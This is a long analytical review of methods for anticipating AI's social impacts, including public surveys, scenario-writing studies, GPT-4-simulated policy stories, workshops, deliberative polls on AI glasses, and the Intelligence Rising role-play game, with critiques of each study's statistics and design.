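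Many also saw advantages in not having the AI. About 26% said people would depend less on technology, 21% that they would learn more skills, and 18% that jobs would be safer. However, 11.9% thought people would grow less without the AI, which contradicts some of these answers.

Two participants imagined nearly the same use of AI, transport for disabled people, but reached opposite verdicts. Both wrote that disabled people would lose out if nobody developed it. One opposed it with full confidence, saying that not developing it would preserve human workers' jobs. The other said that not developing it would avoid malfunctions, but still supported it.

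Overall, 83% wanted their chosen use developed. At the start, 86.1% had said that Tech-X should exist and 85.4% that Tech-X 10 should. These figures do not show whether the questionnaire changed anyone's mind, because the first questions concerned a whole technology and the last one a single use. The published percentages do allow a closer look:

| | Use should be developed | Use should not be developed |
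|---|---|---|
| Tech-X should exist | 231 | 23 |
| Tech-X should not exist | 13 | 28 |

More than half of the 51 people who rejected their use had already rejected Tech-X. The 36 people whose two answers differed may have changed their minds, or they may have thought the use better or worse than the technology in general.

Mun and colleagues also tested which ratings were associated with the final verdict. The harm of not developing the use had the largest coefficient (0.27), followed by the benefit of not developing it (−0.20) and the benefit of developing it (0.16). Neither kind of harm from developing it had a statistically significant effect. They conclude that asking people about not developing a use gives deeper insight into their opinions.

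This seems right, but each coefficient has a standard error of 0.06 or 0.07, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The influence may also run the other way, because people who already want a technology are likely to rate its absence as more harmful. Researchers would have to ask for the verdict both before and after the questions, or let a random half of the participants skip the questions, to find out whether the questions affect the verdict.

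### The same uses for everyone

The 83% approval is weak evidence about AI uses in general, because participants had picked their own uses. *Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), the team's follow-up, fixed this by using set descriptions. Of its 197 American participants, recruited on Prolific, 100 were shown five jobs that AI might take over and the other 97 were shown five health tools. The percentages below are converted from the published averages.

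| AI system | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 52% | 56% |
| Elementary school teacher | 38% | 43% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Interviewer for government benefits | 58% | 61% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Medical advice | 67% | 62% |
| Lifestyle coach | 81% | 70% |
| Summaries of health research | 89% | 80% |
| Nutrition planner | 93% | 85% |
| Suggestions for healthier food | 90% | 79% |

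The teacher was the only system that a majority thought should not be developed. Approval averaged 59% for the jobs and 84% for the health tools. *Particip-AI* also found more opposition to uses at work. Of the participants who considered one, 28% rejected it, compared with 14% of those who considered a use in personal life.

Approval of AI doing the jobs also fell as the education they require rose, but the study had only one job at each level. The teacher may have scored low more because the job involves children than because it requires a degree. Approval of the health tools fell as their risk level under the EU's AI Act rose, from food suggestions up to medical advice.

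Participants gave a verdict and then explained it. Most weighed costs and benefits, especially for IT support (91.0%) and the nutrition planner (92.8%). Appeals to a rule or principle were most common for the teacher (30.0%), as in "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly". These appeals were associated with rejection, and a more accurate system might not persuade the people who made them. Still, only 7% of answers about what would change the verdict were classed as "not applicable", a category that included answers saying nothing would change it.

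Of all the answers to that question, 53% mentioned how well the system works, 40% how people use it and 36% its effect on society. An earlier version of the paper, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, reverses the order of the last two, with 32% for use and 42% for society. It had the same participants but used OpenAI's o1-mini rather than its GPT-4o to code the answers. o1-mini also coded 62% of the rationales about the AI lawyer as appealing to fairness, while GPT-4o coded 41% that way. Rankings that depend on machine coding, including those in *Particip-AI*, therefore need some caution.

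### Imagination, news and fiction

One objection to all these studies is that participants may repeat what they have read in the news or seen in films. That would not make their ideas wrong, but if hundreds of people draw on the same few stories, asking more of them adds less information than if they had formed their ideas independently.

Films do not seem to dominate people's fears about AI. Extinction came up in 5.8% of the *Particip-AI* answers about misuse, well behind misinformation and financial loss. Anthropic (2026) found a similar pattern in its Public Record survey, in which 51,993 Americans chose their worries from a list of 20 harms. The most common were job loss (64%), losing the ability to think for oneself (56%) and misinformation (52%). Criminal use and surveillance worried more people than AI "going rogue". Anthropic notes that the leading fears all have precedents in older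 technologies, such as automation and social media.

News is harder to rule out because it covers all of these subjects. Some of the survey's results suggest second-hand knowledge. Job loss worried 70% of people who never use AI, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. About a fifth of those who feared dependence on AI said they would feel significant disruption if it disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not fear dependence. But people can also observe AI's effects on others. Educators were among those most worried about dependence, and in the Claude interviews they were at least 2.5 times as likely as average to report seeing people's thinking skills decline.

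Direct experience seems to matter more among regular users. The most common concern in the interviews was unreliability (26.7%), and one Brazilian user complained of having to take photos to convince the AI that it was wrong. These users volunteered to talk to a product made by the company that ran the study, so their answers can't be generalized to the public.

None of these studies reports what participants had read or watched. A simple first test would be to compare how often people name each harm with how often the news covers it, perhaps using the articles that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected.

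Participants can now also borrow ideas from chatbots. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. One answer printed in *Particip-AI* consists of headings such as "Public perception and resistance to adoption", which looks like chatbot output, though that is only a guess.

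## Stories about AI written by news readers, chatbot users and professionals

*Particip-AI* gave people a separate box for each benefit and harm. This makes the answers easy to count, but they show little about how one harm leads to another, a connection people have to make when they write a story. In 2023, Kieslich and colleagues used scenario writing to study how generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video, might affect the news. They compared news consumers, content creators and technology developers, all living in the European Union.

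### Three groups imagine the future of news

The researchers recruited 52 people for each group through Prolific. Any EU resident could join as a news consumer. Content creators had a current or former job in journalism, marketing, communications or creative writing, and technology developers worked in information technology. These rules are loose enough to count an advertising copywriter as a content creator and an office network administrator as a technology developer, so the professionals are not necessarily experts on news or AI.

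Everyone received £11 and the same instructions, except that each group wrote about a main character in its own role, because people in a trial run had trouble imagining characters whose lives they did not know. This probably improved the stories, but it makes the groups harder to compare, because a story about a news reader is likely to dwell on the reader's feelings whoever writes it. Participants also read in the introduction that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three appeared among the impacts in the stories.

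The researchers removed 20 of the 156 stories for being off topic, including 12 by news consumers. They removed another 17 that showed at least two of four warning signs: a high score from an AI-text detector, less than 20 minutes spent writing, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, or a resemblance to ChatGPT's usual stories. That left 35 stories by news consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by technology developers. About nine in ten of these writers were white and seven in ten had a degree.

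One content creator wrote about a woman called Emily, whose troubles begin when news organisations start to rely on AI-written articles to save money. The table below paraphrases the story and gives the theme each part illustrates.

| What happens in the story | Theme |
|---|---|
| News organisations use more AI-written articles to cut costs | Media quality, damaged by economic pressure |
| Outlets that check their facts lose ground to faster AI-written news | Labour |
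| Journalists struggle to compete, and thorough investigations become rare | Media quality |
| The AI amplifies biased accounts, and society becomes more polarised | Media quality |
| Emily sets out to warn the public | Remedy: collective action |
| She and other creators make videos and articles that teach people to read critically | Remedy: restoring journalistic quality |

The fourth row could just as well illustrate social cohesion, a theme that includes polarisation. Such choices are hard to avoid when one sentence describes two effects. Two researchers separately coded the same 30 stories and merged their lists of codes, then one of them coded the other 89 alone. The whole team read the extracted passages, a check that would catch wrong labels but not impacts the coder had overlooked.

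### Impacts that every group named

The coding produced 50 impacts in ten themes. Kieslich and colleagues marked which groups had named each impact, and adding up their marks gives the following totals.

| Who named the impact | Number | Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 9 | Job loss, errors, sensationalism, bias, trouble telling fact from fiction, fake news, political consequences, polarisation, poor media literacy |
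| Two groups | 21 | For example manipulation, discrimination, clickbait and loss of revenue |
| News consumers only | 11 | For example mental harm, media fatigue, copyright problems and a monopoly on opinion |
| Technology developers only | 5 | Hacking, loss of control, threats to free expression, lack of regulation, weaker journalistic integrity |
| Content creators only | 4 | Confusion of journalism with advertising, unexplained output, information chaos, public dissatisfaction |

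News consumers, who were chosen without regard to profession, named 33 of the 50 impacts, compared with 30 for technology developers and 26 for content creators, although they wrote the fewest stories. This is a good result for lay participants, but content creators may have written in more depth about fewer subjects. Kieslich and colleagues report that content creators' stories about media quality were richer than those of the other groups.

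The 20 impacts that only one group named are weaker evidence of cognitive diversity than they look. The marks record whether a group named an impact, not how often. An impact that came up in one of the 119 stories could only belong to one group, and if it came up in two, both stories would come from the same group about a third of the time by chance. Some of the differences may also come from the labels. "Hacking" is listed only for developers and "cybersecurity" only for news consumers, but the published example from a news consumer is about criminals who hack a radio station.

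Differences in emphasis are more convincing. News consumers wrote more about well-being and whether they could trust the media, content creators about the quality of journalism, and technology developers about security. The writers' circumstances also seem to have shaped the plots, since some in Poland connected AI-made disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine. However, each group was assigned its own character to write about, which may have produced some of the differences. Asking half of each group to write about another group's character would show how much.

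All three groups gave similar attention to labour, politics, legal rights, education and social cohesion. The researchers note that jobs and disinformation were already prominent in public debate. Nobody mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts often list, but the instructions had pointed the writers towards the media.

### Would a label help?

After writing their stories, participants considered a rule from the draft AI Act that would require publishers and others to disclose their use of generative AI. They explained whether the rule would change what happened in their story, and the researchers sorted the answers.

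| Expected effect | News consumers | Technology developers | Content creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective | 13 (39%) | 17 (44%) | 13 (34%) |
| Partly effective | 9 (27%) | 7 (18%) | 7 (18%) |
| Not effective | 5 (15%) | 7 (18%) | 11 (29%) |

In the remaining answers, participants expected a small effect, expected the same outcome by another route, were unsure, or wrote something that did not apply to the story. Content creators were the most sceptical, but there were so few participants that the gap between 29% and 15% could easily be due to chance.

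The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages. Supporters thought labels would help readers judge what they saw. Sceptics said readers would get used to labels, as smokers do to warnings on cigarette packs, and that people who spread fake news on purpose would not label it. They disagreed mostly about how readers and people who spread fake news would behave, which researchers can study once labels are in use.

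Participants also proposed remedies, many before being asked. Technology developers favoured technical fixes such as automatic fact-checking, while content creators put more weight on copyright protection. As far as the researchers knew, some proposals were new to the debate about the AI Act. These included giving only vetted people access to generative AI and keeping it out of news about politics and war.

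### Hopes for oneself and fears for society

The news study asked for negative impacts, so it could not show whether people expected more harm than good. *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) asked 135 people in the United States to write a story about personal chatbots five years ahead and let them choose whether to describe desirable or undesirable effects. Participants then explained why those effects mattered to them. They saw a screenshot of ChatGPT and a short description of what chatbots could and could not do. They took 45 minutes on average and received $9.75.

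The researchers dropped 15 stories that were not about chatbots. They also wrote to 16 people whose stories a detection program had flagged as probably machine-written, and 14 of them withdrew. Of the 106 remaining stories, 51 were about everyday private life, 21 about business, 15 about creative work, 9 about medicine and 6 about education.

| | For individuals | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable impacts | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
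| Undesirable impacts | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

A story could fall into more than one cell: 47 contained something desirable and 54 something undesirable. But only 5 of the 47 included a benefit to society, while 26 of the 54 included a harm to it. The writers hoped for confidence, company, better health advice and less drudgery at work. They feared that people would lose the ability to think, create and talk to each other, and that a few large companies would gain power as jobs disappeared. *Particip-AI* found a similar focus on personal uses.

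Kieslich and colleagues conclude that regulators could not remove most of these fears by making the technology safer, because the fears concerned what happens when people rely on chatbots that work. That seems broadly right, though the task may have encouraged this pattern in the stories. People who have to write a plot about a *personal* chatbot will naturally give the benefits to its owner.

The study also collected rare ideas. One person thought that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion, and another that lonely users would have fewer children. A survey with a fixed list of harms would probably have included neither.

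The researchers then tested whether nine characteristics of the writers, including age, income, education and chatbot use, were associated with describing desirable or undesirable impacts. The only statistically significant association was that white participants described undesirable impacts more often (30 of 51) than other participants (24 of 55). Kieslich and colleagues call this surprising, because AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour, and they treat it as exploratory. It may be a false positive. Nine characteristics and two outcomes make 18 tests, and 18 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 60% chance of producing at least one false positive. Neither statistical model as a whole did significantly better than chance.

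### The value and the price of a story

Stories add to a list of harms mainly by showing what causes them. In one story from the news study, a journalist called Alejandro suspects that an AI system is unreliable but knows that it would save him time. A list would record only "errors". Alejandro already knows about the errors, so a warning would probably do little for him, and a longer deadline might do more. Kieslich and colleagues therefore also coded people's motives, and found characters who caused harm out of malice, through negligence and under economic pressure. The same false article may call for prosecution in the first case, training in the second and different working conditions in the third.

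Stories also tend to include a victim and somebody who could act. Barnett and Diakopoulos's crowd workers never asked who is responsible for a harm, but the story writers often did, because their characters made decisions and other characters objected.

These advantages require time and money. A crowd worker got 50 cents for a rating. A chatbot story cost almost twenty times as much, and somebody then had to read and code it. The researchers also discarded 24% of the news stories and 21% of the chatbot stories. Coding by hand limits the number of stories, which makes comparisons between groups unreliable, as the 18 tests show.

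Writers also often borrow familiar plots. Brave reporters who fight misinformation were common in the news study, and the villains were often right-wing or populist politicians. These characters may reflect what the writers expect, or only what they have seen in films and newspapers. Both studies offered a bonus for the best stories, which had to be creative as well as plausible, and this may have encouraged drama.

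The stories also contain no probabilities. If 26 of 106 people write about harm to society, this doesn't mean that people think such harm is 25% likely. Detail can mislead, because a series of events is less likely than any one of them. Suppose a story has five steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before. The chance that the whole story comes true is $0.7^5$, or about 17%, although each step seems likely.

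### Language models write the stories

Language models can produce impacts and stories at almost no cost. In a 2024 study, Allaham and Diakopoulos further trained GPT-3 and the small open model Mistral-7B on news descriptions of AI's harms. They compared the results with those of GPT-4 and an instruction-following version of Mistral-7B, neither of which had this extra training, on coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. The news-trained Mistral-7B did about as well as the much larger GPT-4. The models without the extra training left gaps in some categories of impact that the news-trained models covered.

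News coverage can therefore broaden a model's list, but it also has gaps. Reporters mostly write about harms that have already happened, have visible victims and come from systems journalists know about. A model trained on their articles should tend to miss slow harms with no single event to report, obscure systems such as many of the 745 government algorithms, and places with few news outlets. It will also learn little about what people lose when nobody builds a system, a question included in *Particip-AI*.

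Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, used GPT-4 to write whole stories about AI and the news. They first gave it only the ten themes from the news study and asked for ten stories on each. The stories repeated the same few subjects.

| Theme | What most of the ten stories included | What none included |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Mental harm (9) | Physical harm |
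| Autonomy | Machines acting on their own (10) | People losing their orientation |
| Social cohesion | Polarisation (9), social divide (9) | Discrimination |
| Political | Manipulation (9), fake news (8) | A monopoly on opinion |
| Security | Hacking (6) | Cybersecurity |

The human writers had an advantage in this comparison, because its themes and impacts came from their own stories and it ignores any new ones that GPT-4 may have produced. Still, the researchers concluded that they should name each of the 50 impacts in the instructions. When they did, GPT-4 adequately depicted 39. It failed to depict discrimination, for instance, perhaps because its makers had trained it to avoid offensive content, and it wrote about anxiety when asked for physical harm.

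None of the 11 failures was among the nine impacts that all three human groups had named. This would happen by chance only about 8% of the time, which weakly suggests that GPT-4 was best at writing about the concerns all three groups shared. These results are for a model from February 2024. Later models are far more capable and may have different gaps.

### Rewriting the future under a law

The researchers then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 of the AI Act and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force. Article 50 is the final version of the transparency duty that the news writers had considered. Each of the 39 impacts had three pairs of stories. Six people read each pair, in varying order, and rated both versions from 1 to 5 for severity, plausibility, the number of people affected and how far the harm fell on vulnerable groups. All 234 raters lived in the United States.

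| Theme | Severity before | Severity with the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 3.78 | 2.89 | −0.89* |
| Autonomy | 3.78 | 3.06 | −0.72* |
| Labour | 3.83 | 3.20 | −0.63* |
| Political | 4.08 | 3.53 | −0.56* |
| Well-being | 3.94 | 3.50 | −0.44* |
| Trustworthiness | 3.44 | 3.09 | −0.36* |
| Media quality | 3.59 | 3.25 | −0.34* |
| Security | 3.67 | 3.56 | −0.11 |
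| Social cohesion | 3.33 | 3.28 | −0.06 |
| Education | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.05 |
| All stories | 3.66 | 3.27 | −0.38* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The raters found the stories quite plausible, scoring the originals 3.94 and the rewritten ones 3.90. Severity rose under the law for one impact, media fatigue. This would make sense, because labels give readers one more thing to process, but the change was small and was based on few ratings.

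Barnett and colleagues present these figures as perceived effects. The raters judged stories generated by GPT-4, which already specified how well the law worked. In one original story, an invented scandal forces a politician out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an AI label and all the readers take notice of the fact-checkers. The news study's participants disagreed about whether readers would do this. GPT-4 could instead have produced a story in which nobody looks at the label, as the sceptics would expect, and the measured benefit would have disappeared.

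GPT-4 also got the law wrong in at least one story. A young journalist, also called Emily, trusts articles with an AI label because she knows that an editor has reviewed them. Article 50, however, exempts text from the labelling duty if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The raters were not lawyers and would have had little reason to notice the error.

The design also has no control. A second version of a story may seem milder just because the model has been told that a law now exists. Rewriting the same stories under an irrelevant law, such as one on fishing quotas, would show how much of the 0.38 points comes from Article 50. The differences between themes are harder to explain this way, and the method seems best suited to finding harms that a law would probably not affect.

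### What lay people would do first

The same GPT-4 stories were the starting point for the 2025 study in which 40 lay participants proposed ways to prevent harm. Barnett and colleagues chose them over stories written by people because human writers tend to mix several impacts in one plot. Plots that link impacts through cause and effect are informative but harder to use in a survey.

A second group of 86 lay participants rated the proposals. They liked most of them, with an average agreement of 5.65 out of 7, and 48% of their ratings were "high priority". Fact-checking accounted for 28% of the highest-rated proposals, followed by transparency and education. Bans and strict limits on AI consistently ranked near the bottom. Governments were the most common actor in the proposals overall but featured in only 10% of the highest-rated ones, compared with 36% for news publishers and 18% for schools.

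Respondents could easily agree with the measures in this survey because they didn't have to give up one to get another. The overall agreement also hid some sharp disputes. "Employers should not replace human jobs with AI" averaged 5.08, but the answers varied far more than usual, which means many people must have strongly agreed while others strongly disagreed.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, added costs and looked for the best combinations of proposals against three harms: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. They scored each combination as

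$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D.$$

Here $M$ is the expected reduction in harm, $C$ the cost and $D$ the lay participants' average rating, and the user chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The researchers, who include specialists in law, policy and journalism, estimated the costs themselves. To find $M$, they had a language model rewrite three stories as if the measures were in force, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rate the change in severity and in the number of people affected.

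The 31 proposals against manipulation can by themselves be combined in more than two billion ways, which is too many to test, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random combinations, then repeatedly mixes parts of the high-scoring ones and makes a few random changes until the scores stop improving. It finds good combinations but not necessarily the best one.

| What counts | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity |
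|---|---|---|
| Harm reduction only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm reduction and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |
| Lay ratings half, the others a quarter each | 2 | 1.19 |

Eleven measures reduced severity only slightly more than three did. Perhaps the other eight add little in reality, or perhaps a story of about 340 words is too short to cover eleven policies. The reductions were also much larger than those human raters had reported for Article 50, which were 0.67 for manipulation and 0.56 for unemployment. This may be partly because the algorithm searches for whatever the model scores most highly, even when the score is a mistake.

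The human ratings of the 2024 stories were a poor standard for judging how well o3-mini can stand in for people, because agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers therefore asked 109 more people to rate 18 of the stories, with about 36 ratings for each. On these, o3-mini's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. These correlations are respectable, but the test covered few stories, and it compared ratings of single stories, while the search depends on the difference between two versions.

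The study also found that lay participants and experts disagreed about some measures against manipulation. The experts ruled out 9 of the 31 measures as legally or technically impossible. Lay participants had given legal action against news organisations that spread fake news an average agreement of 5.8 out of 7, but the experts thought it incompatible with a free press. The experts also rejected requiring social media companies to label AI-generated posts, because nobody can reliably detect them. Both groups favoured transparency by news publishers about their own use of AI, which doesn't require detection because publishers know how they made their articles. Lay participants gave this measure a perfect 7, and the experts gave it the lowest possible cost rating.

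### Stories in official risk assessments

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos have argued for making stories part of official practice. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI* (2024), they proposed "scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning" to address what they saw as weaknesses in existing impact assessments. EU law requires companies to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, and many companies use checklists of known ones. Open stories can bring up harms that nobody has thought of yet, which a checklist would miss. In 2026, their *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* applied the idea to assessments of systemic risk and added a guidebook for scientists, policymakers and legislators.

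They expect three gains: assessments that include more people, pay more attention to the setting in which people use AI, and identify impacts before they occur. The news and chatbot studies support the first two fairly well. The third is untested because nobody has compared the stories with later events. The news stories are set in about 2028, so such a comparison will soon be possible, at least for impacts as concrete as job losses in newsrooms.

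## Workshops, citizen deliberation, role-play games and Delphi panels

In workshops, deliberative polls, role-play games and Delphi panels, participants hear from each other, and often from specialists, before they finish. Story writers and crowd workers answer alone, so nobody is there to object if one of them misunderstands how a chatbot works or forgets about the people it affects.

Organisers hope that discussion improves the answers. An improvement could be a longer list of impacts, better-informed opinions or more accurate forecasts, and a method may achieve one of these without the others. To show that discussion caused an improvement, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who did the same task without it.

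### Managers and workers imagine an AI boss

*Scenarios in Computing Research* found that 20 of 59 works used workshops to generate their scenarios. A more recent example is *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), in which managers and workers discussed "manager clones", AI agents that would exercise a manager's authority. The researchers used design fiction, a technique in which people explore an invented product as if it existed.

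Each workshop lasted about two hours. After introductions, managers imagined delegating authority to a clone, and workers imagined taking instructions from one. Everyone had reserved turns to speak, and managers and workers alternated who went first. The researchers encouraged workers to challenge the managers' ideas.

These rules address Dalkey's worry about dominant speakers, which is greater when some participants are used to giving orders. But encouraging workers to object also steers them, since they will probably raise more objections than they would have unprompted.

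Such a workshop produces accounts of the same future from both the person who delegates and the person who has to obey. A worker can point out a problem while the manager is still describing the idea, which can't happen when people write separate stories. However, because managers and workers sat in the same room, the workshop cannot show what the workers would have said among themselves.

Other workshops start from what people want. In *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), groups of seven to nine people first described desirable futures ten years ahead and AI's role in them. In a second session, they planned actions that could bring those futures about. This suits Kieslich and colleagues' third type of scenario, which describes how to reach a target, but a group that starts from a desirable future may spend little time on what could go wrong.

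The number of participants can make workshops look more informative than they are. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three workshops about AI agents, which had 8, 6 and 43 participants. The largest was for officials, AI experts, companies and non-profit organisations, who worked in five groups. If one person in a group raises privacy and the others build on it, the idea has come up only once, even though several people support it. The largest workshop is therefore closer to five observations than to 43 for judging how often an idea would come up.

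### A deliberative poll on AI glasses

A *deliberative poll* measures the same people's opinions before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the late 1980s. Organisers have used it in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the website Democracy Technologies.

In November 2025, Meta and Stanford held one on AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports on the 319 people in the United States who took part:

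1. Participants completed a survey.
2. They received briefing materials, which an advisory committee had vetted, with arguments for and against each proposal. More than half (56.5%) also questioned a chatbot that could draw only on these materials.
3. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet members to talk and intervened if anyone was uncivil.
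4. The groups wrote questions, which experts with competing views answered in a joint session.
5. Participants completed the survey again. A control group completed both surveys but took no part in anything else.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after | Don't know or no answer, before | Don't know or no answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide when to record | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.3% | 3.9% |
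| The same, in ten years | 21.8% | 16.2% | 60.0% | 71.2% | 11.2% | 4.3% |
| The user controls processing and recording | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| The same, in ten years | 74.1% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 5.2% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| No rules for use in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Governments decide about use in public | 31.6% | 38.9% | 48.8% | 46.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
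| Workplaces and schools decide about use there | 62.7% | 80.4% | 20.6% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Some of these shifts come largely from people who had no opinion at the start. For example, support for government control rose by 7.3 points while "don't know" answers fell by 7.4, and the average rating barely moved. But opposition to glasses that record on their own rose by 18 points, nearly twice the fall in "don't know" answers, so some people must have moved from the middle of the scale or changed sides.

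The questions about ten years ahead come closest to anticipation. Told to imagine that many people wore AI glasses, participants gave almost the same final answers as for the present, but their reasons changed. Many expected that the technology would by then handle recording on its own more reliably, and some added new worries, such as a loss of critical thinking. A poll that reported only percentages would not have shown this change in reasons.

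In another forum that month, with 503 people in the United States and India, participants were cautious about letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became more open to the idea if, for example, users had to approve the final action. Such conditions are useful to a company designing a product, but they are preferences, so later events can't prove them wrong.

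### Why people became more positive about AI

The forums also asked participants whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share who said it did was higher after the forum than before, by between 1.1 points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. In the United States, it rose from 49.8% to 54.4% at the 2023 forum and from 38.2% to 47.2% at the 2025 forum. The starting share was 11.6 points lower in the 2025 American sample than in the 2023 one, a larger difference than the rise at either forum.

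Participants' own experience with chatbots may have improved their opinion of AI more than the arguments they heard. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between the two surveys in 2023, and some people evidently tried one because of the event. A few days of discussion also cannot change how much good AI has already done in someone's life, so the results do not establish that people like AI more once they understand it.

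A control group is the right tool for this problem because it shows how opinions change without the event. But it is hard to keep the control group comparable to the participants, as the 2023 forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States showed.

| Stage of the 2023 forum | To deliberate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 16,344 in total | |
| Interested in taking part | 5,476 in total | |
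| Assigned to a group | 3,974 | 1,502 |
| Completed the final survey | 1,545 (39%) | 1,108 (74%) |

People in the control group only had to fill in another survey, while the others had to give up a weekend. Those who turned up were probably more interested in AI, or more willing to listen, than those who didn't. Chang and colleagues weighted the groups by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. I am more cautious, because the weights don't correct for interest in AI.

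The t-tests that Chang and colleagues used probably overstate the statistical significance of the results as well, because they treat each participant as independent even though participants spent a weekend together in small groups.

Even a perfect control group would show only the effect of the whole event. To separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing, the experts' answers or the chatbot, the organisers would need a third group that read the materials and then went straight to the final survey.

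A shift in opinion is not evidence of accuracy if deliberation can move people either way on much the same statement. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose in all four countries, by between 0.1 and 10.6 points. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that a similar statement lost approval a year later, at a forum on AI agents that Meta and Stanford held in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. The countries and the technology were different, so both shifts could be reasonable.

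Participants in the 2024 forum understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still had difficulty with more technical matters, such as why AI systems produce false statements. This is the best evidence that the forums teach people something, although knowing more about today's AI does not necessarily make someone better at anticipating its effects.

To guard against bias, the organisers have outsiders vet the briefing, present both sides in the materials, and use software to moderate the groups so that no human moderator can favour a view. But the advisory committee that approves the materials also supplies many of the experts, and participants judge proposals that others wrote. If the briefing omits a harm, participants have to raise it themselves, and the final survey still has no question about it.

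Meta also sells the kind of product that participants were discussing. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* accurately reports that participants wanted transparency and control over personalised AI, then describes future AI products as "deeply empowering". This does not show that the company distorted the poll. The organisers could test whether the briefing steers opinion by giving a random half of the groups materials written by a critic of the company.

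### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-play game about a race to build advanced AI. Players have to deal with rivals who may be lying, whereas participants in a workshop or poll can recommend that companies cooperate on safety without having to cooperate themselves. The game grew out of unstructured exercises in 2017 and 2018, and its designers published a description of an early version in 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

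Most games had 8 to 12 players, but those at conferences had up to 60. Four teams play two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. On each turn, teams negotiate, decide which AI research to pursue and describe in their own words the policy actions they choose, such as bribing a rival's employees. They commit to their choices without knowing what the other teams have chosen, and may keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then works out what happens, taking account of each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

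Teams do research to advance along a "technology tree", which shows the earlier advances that each new one depends on. The tree ends with "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe, and the odds are better if the players have invested in safety.

The game can show how reasonable decisions combine to produce a bad result. For example, a company speeds up because its competitor might, its government protects it, and a rival government prepares an attack because it fears being dominated. The facilitators often saw versions of this. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computer chips led China to invade Taiwan.

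It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the players. The table below pairs some common outcomes with features of the game that may have made them more likely.

| Common outcome | Feature of the game |
|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Teams spy on each other and steal research | Teams have cyber power to use and can act in secret |
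| Several teams reach the most advanced AI on the last turn | Facilitators can announce a breakthrough that everyone may use |
| The ending depends on luck | Dice help decide whether the AI is safe |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the first of these features deliberately, so the slowness of governments in the game is poor evidence that real governments will be slow. But one result is harder to attribute to the rules. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the option of delaying the final system because of safety concerns, and no team took it, although many players already worried about AI safety. In some games, development paused earlier, which often prevented a catastrophe. This suggests that stopping is easier before anyone has a finished system, though the players faced no real consequences for taking risks.

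The players differed from typical citizens. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism community, where many people are concerned about AI risk.

The record of the game sessions is also thin. Three facilitators designed the game, ran all the sessions and later co-wrote the study, but they filled in a report form for only 17 sessions. For the study, each facilitator listed lessons separately, and a colleague who had not run any sessions then helped them group the lists. This reduces the influence of one person's memory, but the three had exchanged experiences for years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

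They believe the game can greatly change players' views, for instance by making rapid AI progress seem possible. This is their impression from talking to players, and a separate study using surveys and interviews was still under way in 2024. Spending a few hours on a game that presents a path to radically transformative AI might well make such a future feel more likely, whether or not it is.

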